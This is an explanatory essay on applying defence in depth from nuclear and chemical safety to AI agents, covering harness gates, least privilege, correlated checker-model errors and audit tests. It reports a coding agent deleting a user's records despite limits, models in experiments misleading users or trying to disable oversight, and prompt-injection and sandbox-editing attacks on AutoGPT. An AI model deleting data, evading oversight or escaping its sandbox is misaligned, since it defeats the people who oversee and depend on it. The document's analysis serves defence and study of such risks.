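# Defence in depth for AI agents: what contractor rules, work permits, inspections and monitoring can and cannot carry over

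## Layers of protection, and why agents are compared to contractors

Defence in depth protects people from harm with several successive layers, so that when one layer fails, the next can still prevent the harm. A layer can be physical, such as the containment building around a reactor, or organisational, such as a rule that a second engineer checks the first one's work. The nuclear industry defined the idea unusually precisely. More recently, engineers and policy researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI models that can act through software as well as answer questions.

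Much of the discussion relies on comparing agents to contractors. A company that gives an agent access to its computers is in roughly the position of a plant manager who lets an outside contractor into the plant, and industry has long experience in keeping contractors from doing damage. It is unclear how much of that practice still works when the worker is a program, because the people who write contractor rules can more or less foresee what a job involves, while an agent may reach its goal by a method that nobody listed.

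### The five levels in a nuclear plant

The standard account of defence in depth is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually known as INSAG-10. It was written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA.

Early reactor designers thought mainly in terms of barriers. A water-cooled reactor typically has four between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel matrix, the cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. But barriers need something else to keep them intact, and a serious accident inside the plant can damage more than one. So designers added levels of protection around them ("level" is the nuclear word for a layer).

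Defence in depth originally had three layers. First, designers left margins between the conditions they expected and those at which equipment would fail. Second, control systems responded to abnormal operation before it could become an accident. Third, dedicated safety systems were meant to keep any accident from becoming severe. For all three layers, engineers chose in advance which possible incidents to design against, based on how often they expected each to happen.

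Two accidents led to more levels being added to the scheme. In 1979, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in the United States, and the investigations showed how much safety depended on the operators and the information their instruments gave them. Later studies found that a substantial time usually passes between the first fault and the point when the core can no longer be saved. Trained staff could use that time, even in an accident the designers had not considered. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to weak regulation, safety culture and emergency planning beyond the site. By the time INSAG-10 was published, the scheme had five levels.

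| Level | Objective | Main means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Safety margins, staff training, preventive maintenance |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Automatic limits on reactor power, periodic tests |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Safety systems that respond to a broken coolant pipe |
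| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | Filtered venting, cooling with any available source of fresh water |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, control of foodstuffs |

Prevention has priority because it is more predictable. Once a plant leaves its normal state, its performance generally deteriorates and measures to limit the damage become less certain to work.

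For work that nobody can fully foresee, the important distinction is between levels 3 and 4. The first three levels deal with events on the list. At level 4, operators may use equipment for purposes its designers never intended, or rig up temporary systems. To handle unforeseen events, nuclear plants therefore relied in large part on trained people with time to think. The IAEA group noted that operators' initiative had helped in situations the procedures did not clearly cover. But it also singled out "errors of commission", meaning wrong actions that the procedures had not anticipated, as a major concern, and pointed to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Such errors are very hard to include in a safety analysis because people can do so many different things, and the same difficulty arises with AI agents.

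INSAG-10 attaches two conditions to the scheme that are easy to lose when another industry borrows it. One is that the levels must be independent, so that a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, does not spread to the levels behind. A fire, for example, can start an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several levels at once. Designers therefore put duplicate systems in separate places and use different kinds of equipment for the same function. Independence also makes safety easier to measure. With several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe moderate failure rates in practice. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each component must be so reliable that it fails too rarely to provide much data.

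The other condition is that having several levels, in the group's words, "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". A good plan for managing accidents does not excuse a poor design either.

The group's successors returned to both points in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum on small modular reactors. They kept the five levels as the starting point for every design. Citing the IAEA's report on the Fukushima accident, they called for more independence between levels. They noted that this is harder to achieve in a compact reactor, where one system may have to serve several purposes. They also wanted guidance worded so that designers would not think they could "eliminate" a level.

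AI safety researchers have adopted the general idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, follows a defence-in-depth model. The 2025 edition had three areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, society's resilience when things go wrong, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The nuclear industry made a similar change when it went from three levels to five. But the Consensus is a non-binding research agenda, with no equivalent of the rule against running with a level missing.

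### What an agent is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools when its goal requires them. A tool here is any software function the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor, a command line or an email account.

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. Separate software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into action. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defines the harness in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* as the part that runs the model repeatedly, handles its requests to use tools and determines when the work ends. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, describes the cycle in more detail.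 The harness assembles the instructions and the task history and sends them to the model. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call (a structured request to, for example, run a particular command). The harness checks the request against its permission rules. If they allow the action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

A tool call has no effect until the harness acts on it, so the harness is the natural place for a gate. Liu points out that a harness without permission checks lets destructive actions through, and that one without a limit on the number of rounds can run indefinitely.

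Liu also distinguishes harnesses from the "agentic workflows" popular in 2023 and 2024. In those workflows, a developer wrote out the sequence of steps and the model filled in some of them. With a harness, the developer writes the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps. This matters for any safeguard that relies on the work being foreseeable, because a safety reviewer could read a whole workflow before anyone ran it, but can read only the conditions set for an agent.

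The running example is a clinic that keeps its appointments in a database on an ageing server and asks an agent to move the database to a new one over a weekend. The agent has to copy the records, check the copy, connect the booking software to the new server and retire the old one. Records could disappear in the copying. Patients' data could leak, perhaps because the agent leaves a temporary copy where outsiders can read it. Or the booking software could fail to find its data, and the clinic would open on Monday unable to see its appointments.

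*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case from *Fortune* in which an investor spent days using a coding agent from Replit to build a prototype on top of a contacts database. The investor set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. An instruction in capital letters is still only text for the model to read, and it does not make the harness block any action.

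### The comparison with a contractor

Nuclear plants had to think about contractors early, because maintenance can take a safety system out of service. The IAEA group wanted every such job to apply defence in depth on a small scale. Before the work, staff evaluate the risk, prepare each action in writing and check that the plant is in a fit state for it. During the work, they stop at set check points to compare results with what they expected. If something goes wrong, they bring the plant to a safe condition chosen beforehand. The organisation doing the work needs a procedure for authorising it, and someone independent verifies the work afterwards. Contractors whose work might affect safety need training much as the plant's own staff do. Direct responsibility for safety stays with the plant's management.

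Outside the nuclear industry, the usual controls on a contractor are much the same. The client limits the job, requires a permit for each hazardous step, inspects the work, supervises it, and holds the contractor liable for the result. A human database specialist at the clinic might get a password that expires on Sunday night and a written order covering two servers. The specialist would need a signature before switching the booking software over, and somebody would compare the two sets of records before anyone wiped the old machine. The clinic's manager would supervise by phone, and the contract would specify who pays for lost data.

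Most of these protections have an obvious counterpart in software. A harness can hold a password that opens only two servers, stop for a signature, run a comparison and record every command. The companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus* lists ten principles for managing agents. A site manager would recognise several of them, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Liability has no direct counterpart, since an agent has no money or licence to lose. The companion report divides responsibility for managing the risks among the people around the agent, from the model's developers to the organisation that uses the agent.

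Lawyers have their own version of the comparison, helped by the coincidence that law and AI both use the word "agent". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, opens with a definition from each field. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to do best on its performance measure. In the common law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and subject to the principal's right of control. The textbook definition includes neither a principal nor a right of control, so anyone who deploys an AI agent and wants it to fit the legal definition has to add both.

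### Lee's case that the methods carry over

In a 2025 Understanding AI article, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that most of what is needed already exists. He was answering a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that as agents become faster and cheaper than people, companies and governments might have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to competitors. Lee thinks this is a false choice. Anyone who hires a person risks that person pursuing other goals at the employer's expense. Societies have developed ways to supervise people that are neither free nor perfect, but they work well enough for most of us to go on hiring.

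Lee relies on least privilege, which means giving a worker only the access a task needs, rather than on a human approving each step. While testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Lee often could not tell what a command was for, grew annoyed by the requests and started granting blanket permission. Employers already apply least privilege to people, with keys that open one office and logins that open some files, but only loosely, because a worker does many different tasks in a week and nobody can predict what each will require. With agents, a company can create a separate copy for each task and run it in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment holding just what the task needs. There is then little reason to watch everything the agent does. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy and tries again.

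The result must eventually be put to use in the world, and for this step Lee draws on how organisations make large decisions. Somebody writes a proposal, and others review it before anyone carries it out. Software companies are particularly rigorous. They track every change so that they can reverse it, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read the new code, and may release it to one per cent of users first. Builders of factories circulate blueprints, and medical scientists submit study plans to a review board. Lee sees no reason to stop these reviews when agents write the proposals. Even a very clever agent will lack some of the reviewers' private knowledge, and a chief executive may notice that a goal is missing only after seeing the blueprints.

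The obvious objection is that these protections slow work down. Lee replies that plans are almost always carried out at the pace of the physical world. If an agent designs a perfect factory in five minutes, the building still takes months or years, so a week of review adds almost nothing to the total time. Banks and hospitals already accept a good deal of delay because a serious mistake would do more harm.

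The clinic's weekend work is harder to protect than a factory. The clinic can give one copy of an agent access to two servers and nothing else. But Lee expects most sandboxes to contain no real user data, which makes a bad attempt easy to discard, whereas this agent must eventually handle real patients' records, and deleting it would not undo a leak. The clinic can also ask for a written plan on Friday and read it, though an agent that meets an unexpected error on Saturday night may depart from it. And because wiping a server can take very little time, the clinic has to create the pause that a building site provides automatically, for instance by leaving the old machine untouched for a week.

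Lee accepts that agents may cause harm and expects some organisations to supervise them badly. Lee also acknowledges the evidence that models can deceive. In experiments from December 2024, Apollo Research gave models conflicting goals, and some misled their users or tried to disable oversight. Lee considers this problem manageable because organisations already protect themselves against executives with hidden motives. The essay sets aside the danger of AI helping people make new viruses, which Lee takes seriously, and that of an AI rapidly improving itself until it overpowers everyone, which Lee doubts will happen.

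A reader commented on the essay that much of the argument depends on the doubt. A sandbox contains an agent only if the agent cannot hack its way out, and human approval protects against an agent only if it cannot persuade the human. Others think the comparison with a contractor already fails for any system that invents its own methods, because nobody can specify work that nobody has thought of yet.

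## How protection adds up, and when it does not

Chemical engineers have a standard way of estimating how much several imperfect layers achieve together. They call it layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. An analyst takes a single accident scenario, such as a tank that overflows because its level gauge sticks, and estimates how often the initiating event (the sticking gauge) happens. The analyst then estimates each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it, and multiplies:

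frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

Suppose a firm does migrations like the clinic's all year round, and its agents attempt a damaging action ten times a year. Three layers protect against these attempts: a password with limited rights, an approver, and a monitor that can halt the agent. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the firm can expect 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 harmful events a year, or one in a century. The method appeals to people who doubt that anyone will build a single perfect safeguard for AI, because no layer has to be very reliable on its own.

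Several chemical companies developed versions of LOPA in the 1990s, and a textbook followed in 2001. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably done several million analyses since then. Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators. A LOPA result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and only if the analyst follows strict rules about what to count. Bridges, Dowell and Massello spend much of their paper complaining that analysts don't follow these rules.

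### What counts as a layer

Engineers usually apply four tests to each layer of protection. The layer must be independent, so that neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer disables it. It must be specific, meaning it can prevent the particular harm in the scenario. It must be dependable, with a failure probability that somebody can justify. And it must be auditable, so that an inspector can check that it still works.

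In one scenario, the clinic's agent wipes the old server before anyone has verified the copy. A sandbox that blocks internet access does not count as protection here, although it would in a separate analysis of data leaks. An instruction telling the agent not to delete anything does not count either, because it relies on the same model that would do the deleting. A password without deletion rights does count, provided the server enforces the restriction. An auditor can check this by logging in with the password and trying to delete something.

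Bridges and colleagues find that analysts have most trouble deciding what a layer includes. A pressure relief valve by itself fails between once in 50 and once in 1,000 demands. But it often has a shut-off valve beside it, and the relief valve is useless if someone leaves the shut-off valve closed. Several companies checked and found a 1 to 4 in 100 chance that a shut-off valve was wrongly closed, even where a tag marked it as sealed open. The committee behind a 2015 handbook therefore decided that plants should assume the whole arrangement fails on 1 in 10 demands until they can prove a lower rate.

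*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. AutoGPT could run inside a container, a kind of sandbox, but early versions let the agent overwrite the file that defined the container. At the next restart, the software would have built the container from the altered file. A realistic failure probability for that sandbox has to include the chance that the agent edits the file.

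LOPA also forbids counting the same people twice, so if one operator misses an alarm, the analyst may not credit a colleague on the same shift as a further layer. Another mistake is to count one shutdown system as two, which makes the risk estimate too low because the calculation ignores the controller that both halves use. A firm makes much the same mistake if it has one model review a command twice, under two different prompts, and counts two layers.

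The values also need evidence from the site. Bridges and colleagues want plants to record a near miss whenever they find that a layer has failed or an event reaches the last layer or two. They expect 20 to 100 such reports for every actual loss, but plants file about two. Reporting could be more complete for agents because a harness can log every blocked action, though someone still has to review the log.

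### One cause, several failures

LOPA's originators say that it does not apply when the layers are not independent, and that the analyst then needs a more elaborate method. The simplest correction is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components.

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures in the firm's example share one cause, so beta is 0.1. Each layer still fails one time in ten. The shared cause has a 0.01 chance of occurring, and it makes every layer fail. The remaining 0.09 is each layer's chance of failing independently, which multiplies as before. The chance that all three fail is therefore about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 0.0107. With ten attempts a year, the firm can expect 0.107 harmful events a year, or one in about nine years instead of one in a century.

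| Number of layers | Harmful events a year, all failures independent | Harmful events a year, beta factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

A fourth layer of the same kind lowers the figure by about 6 per cent, and adding more layers can never bring it below 0.1. Keeping three layers and halving the beta factor brings it down to 0.059. The firm would therefore do better to look for what its layers have in common than to add another.

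*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for cases where several similar components had failed from the same root cause within a limited time. Its suggested beta factors range from 11 per cent for pressure relief valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers, with shutdown valves at 12 per cent and gas detectors at 15 per cent. The industry's 2013 data handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent for the same equipment. In the firm's example, raising the beta factor from 5 to 20 per cent would increase the expected harm from 0.059 to 0.205 events a year.

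These figures describe groups of similar components, and a password and a human approver should have less in common than two gas detectors. The figures also varied widely, and some installations recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment. But specialists in this kind of estimate wrote the handbook, and their values were still too low by a factor of two or more.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows how backups can fail from a shared cause. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should. Then a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all of them at once. A few generators had a different, air-cooled design. Two of these stayed dry but could not deliver power because the water had reached their switchboards. Only one generator, at reactor 6, kept working. The operators could not keep reactors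 1, 2 and 3 cooled, and all three cores melted.

A second copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the first. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. Programmers at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But on more than 1,200 inputs at least two versions failed together, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Programmers working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

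Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method, objected that the experiment had not followed all of the method's development rules. Voting could still help, but people could no longer assume that separate authors would make independent errors.

### When one model checks another

Many organisations now use one language model to check another's work, because models are cheaper and faster than people. They might naturally hope that a checker from another company will make different mistakes.

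*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the study controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

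It might seem that a large enough panel would solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge a thousand pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation *φ*:

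effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the thousand items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, so people also make mistakes in common, but fewer.

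Even a measured correlation between models can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Still, the pattern resembles the fixed 0.01 in the beta-factor sum, because everything fails on some cases and comparing models two at a time does not reveal how many.

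For a single checker, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The study tested 15 open models, taking each model's verdict from both its written answer and its internal activations. With verdicts read from the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Choosing a more accurate checker seems likely to help more than choosing one from a different family.

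If two layers in the firm's example each fail one time in ten and their errors have that correlation of 0.26, both fail about 3.3 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. This corresponds to a beta factor of roughly 0.28, higher than any value SINTEF suggested. The calculation is only an illustration, because the experiment used short factual claims and not proposed actions. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when one model judges something another has written.

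Their paper also offers a partial test that needs no answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these cases make up a larger share of the errors when the models are more consistent.

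A second model's objection is useful, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the clinic's agent misreads the old database's date format and turns 4 March into 3 April. A reviewing model may well make the same mistake and approve the copy. A receptionist who compares next week's appointments on the old and new systems can catch the error, because that check does not rely on either model to interpret the dates.

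The training methods meant to stop agents from attempting damaging actions may also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current models: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are prone to fail under the same five conditions, including when a model only pretends to have the goals its trainers want and when work is about as hard to evaluate as to do. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations directly, is prone to fail under only two.

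Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, as they reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments. They left out monitoring and other controls around the model, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques they analysed.

### Holes, and who makes them

Most people who talk about layers of defence picture slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture to a pub in 1987, where the British psychologist James Reason was struggling with a book on human error. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added the holes. The comparison to cheese came later, from Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air accident investigations. Reason distinguished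 active failures, such as an operator's wrong action, from latent conditions, such as poor training or maintenance, which can be present in an organisation for years before they matter.

Leveson, whose experiment with Knight had undermined one assumption of independence, thinks the Swiss cheese model makes another by treating the barriers as independent and the alignment of holes as partly random. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel consider the model too static and linear, and Dekker worries that it encourages people to perfect each component and neglect the system as a whole. Others complain that it doesn't help practitioners decide what counts as a hole. In a 2005 survey of health professionals who felt comfortable with the model, only half understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident.

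Reason replied that the Swiss cheese model was never a scientific theory that an experiment could refute, and that its practical usefulness matters more. Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics attack the simplified drawing of 2000 and overlook earlier versions. One earlier version had a path, missing from the 2000 drawing, that led directly from managers' decisions to the state of the barriers. This partly answers Leveson, because the path shows how one decision, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can open holes in every slice at once.

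Agents give a further reason to doubt that holes line up by chance. Unlike a leaking pipe, an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route to its goal. The layers may also share a blind spot. If the people who set the clinic's access limits did not think of an action, whoever wrote the approval rules and the monitor's alarms probably did not either, especially if they were the same people. The beta factor could therefore be much higher for novel actions than for routine ones.

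The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how several defences can weaken together. In a plant with several defences, breaching one has no visible effect because the others still hold. Meanwhile, everyone is under pressure to save money and effort, so people cut corners a little at a time without seeing what others have already cut, and the defences decay together. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns had each made sense to the people making them.

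At the clinic, for example, somebody might give the agent a password with broader access because the narrow one kept interrupting the work. Nothing bad happens, since an approver still looks at each deletion. Later the approver starts to skim because there is a backup, but nobody has tested it since spring.

Rasmussen did not think wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them. Software can help somewhat with this, since the clinic can send a harmless forbidden command through the harness every week and see which layer stops it.

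The American political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an extra layer can do harm, first in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and again in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. An added part can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as a late safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Extra people can also make everyone less careful, since each guard assumes that another is watching, and every additional guard is a potential thief. Managers who feel well protected may also take bigger risks.

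Some of this applies directly to agents. Kim, Liu and colleagues mention a filter that cleans up incoming text but also removes safety instructions that a later check relies on. A monitoring model that reads everything the clinic's agent reads is also one more place patients' records can leak from. In the firm's example with shared causes, the fourth layer prevents only about one harmful event in 150 years, so even rare harm caused by the layer could outweigh the harm it prevents.

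Sagan's main opponents were researchers who studied organisations with unusually good safety records. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts had described how crews on US aircraft carriers constantly listen in on and cross-check each other during landings, a setting where redundancy seemed to work very well. La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that the researchers had described how some organisations achieve high reliability, and had never promised that those organisations could prevent every accident. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Sagan did not want to abolish redundancy either. But carrier crews train together and talk constantly, whereas a model, an approver and a backup system at a clinic may have nobody who looks after all three.

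### Which layers agents actually have

Kim, Liu and colleagues also checked six open-source agents, three for coding and three for web use, for ten kinds of defence. Many of the defences they found were only partial, and all six projects change quickly.

| Defence | What it does | Coding agents (of 3) | Web agents (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Filter what the agent reads | 0 | 3 |
| Output checks | Filter what the agent does or writes | 3 | 3 |
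| Access control | Limits which resources the agent can reach | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | Records what the agent does | 3 | 3 |
| Human approval | Asks a person before sensitive actions | 3 | 0 |
| Privilege separation | Gives different parts of the system different rights | 1 | 1 |
| Credential management | Keeps passwords and similar secrets away from the model | 0 | 3 |
| Information flow control | Tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 0 | 0 |
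| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a safety rule holds | 0 | 0 |
| Identity management | Establishes who is acting, and on whose authority | 0 | 0 |

The monitoring is weaker than it appears in the table. All six agents keep records that a person can read afterwards, but none has software that checks them for suspicious patterns. An approver's mistakes could therefore accumulate in the log unnoticed, which is the hidden decay that worried Rasmussen.

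Published research has gaps as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by which part of an agent a threat targets and how quickly it takes effect. Seven cells had no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them. No benchmark tested the slow threats, such as a planted memory that changes the agent's behaviour weeks later. One person did all the sorting, and the survey leaves out most defences that companies use but have not written up.

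Chu also argues that a control on one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another part. If so, an agent with ten protections, each guarding a different part, may have only one against any given attack, and LOPA would count only that one.

AutoGPT shows how a single method of attack can get past several protections. Kim, Liu and colleagues examined five known vulnerabilities in AutoGPT. For three of them, the attack could begin with prompt injection, the planting of instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The developers' patches blocked particular consequences, for instance by making certain files read-only, but left the agent just as open to planted instructions.

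In another case, a web page could contain hidden codes that control how a terminal displays text. AutoGPT passed these to the operator's screen, where they could conceal a command that had already run or trick the operator into approving a malicious one. The operator relied on a screen that the attacker could rewrite, so human approval was not a fully separate layer from the software. A later version filters out such codes, which Kim, Liu and colleagues regard as a partial fix.

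## Limiting the job: scope, access and closed environments

If an agent has no means of taking an action, nobody needs to approve that action or watch for it. Limiting the job is therefore usually the first layer, for agents as for contractors. A client and a contractor agree on a scope of work that sets out the deliverable (what the contractor will hand over), the boundary of the site, the budget and the schedule. They also list exclusions, which are work the contractor must leave alone. A roofer's scope might exclude the electrical wiring, even where it runs under the tiles.

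If the roofer then finds rotten beams, the job has to grow. The usual procedure is for both sides to sign a change order before the extra work starts. This is a written amendment that sets out the extra work and its effect on the price and dates. Even if the roofer is right about the beams, the client decides whether to pay for the extra work.

| In a contract | For an agent | What can hold the limit |
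|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | The task and a description of the finished result | Tests of the result, which cover only part of it |
| Site boundary | The files, databases and networks within reach | Account permissions, a sandbox, a firewall |
| Budget | Caps on spending and computing power | Billing limits and quotas |
| Schedule | A time limit | Passwords that expire, a timer that ends the job |
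| Exclusions | Forbidden operations | Accounts that lack the necessary rights |
| Change order | A request for more access | An administrator who grants one extra right for one purpose |

A roofer can walk across a line on a site plan, so the client relies on the roofer reading the plan and not wanting to pay damages. On a computer, the owner can often make a boundary impossible for an agent to cross, but it is hard to know where to put the boundary.

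### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles for shared computers, including least privilege, which Lee relies on for agents. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, may matter more for novel actions. The owner starts from no access and lists what is permitted, which avoids having to think of every harmful action in order to forbid it. Mistakes in a list of permissions are also easier to find. If the owner forgets a permission, legitimate work stops and someone complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years. Suppose the clinic blocks the command that deletes a database. The agent could still destroy the records by overwriting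 every row. An account that can only read the old database prevents both, even if nobody thought of overwriting.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its method as it works, and the privileges it needs depend on that method. Whoever writes the scope has to guess what those privileges will be. If the scope is too narrow, the work keeps stopping, and if it is too wide, the agent has more authority than it needs.

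A program with more access than it needs can do harm even when it works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on its own use, so engineers let it write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, so the billing information was lost.

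Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own home directory, and no way to indicate which it was using. The code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a particular file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would hand the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing records could not name them as the output file.

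Agents are vulnerable to the same confusion. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack, because a stranger's text induces the agent to use the authority it holds for its user. At the clinic, someone could type instructions into the notes field of an appointment, and the agent would read them while checking the copy. Tymshare's compiler never treated the file name as an instruction, but a language model receives the user's request and the patient's note in the same stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which one to follow.

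### Three tests for a limit

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on what this would take. The panel worried that a malicious user could write programs to subvert the machine's existing controls, which designers had built to contain accidents, assuming nobody would attack on purpose. Testers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson pointed out that even if they had failed, this would not have shown that the system was secure.

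Anderson's tests apply to any mechanism that checks a program's access to files and other resources. Every relevant access must go through the mechanism, the program must be unable to modify it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it works correctly.

In an audit from October 2026, Li and colleagues applied these tests to the main defences for agents. Instructions in the prompt fail all of them. The agent can bypass an instruction because the model may not follow it. An attacker's text can override the instruction because the model's input contains both the instruction and the text it is supposed to control. Nobody can verify the instruction because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect.

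| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by their source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks, which are programs that check each tool call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

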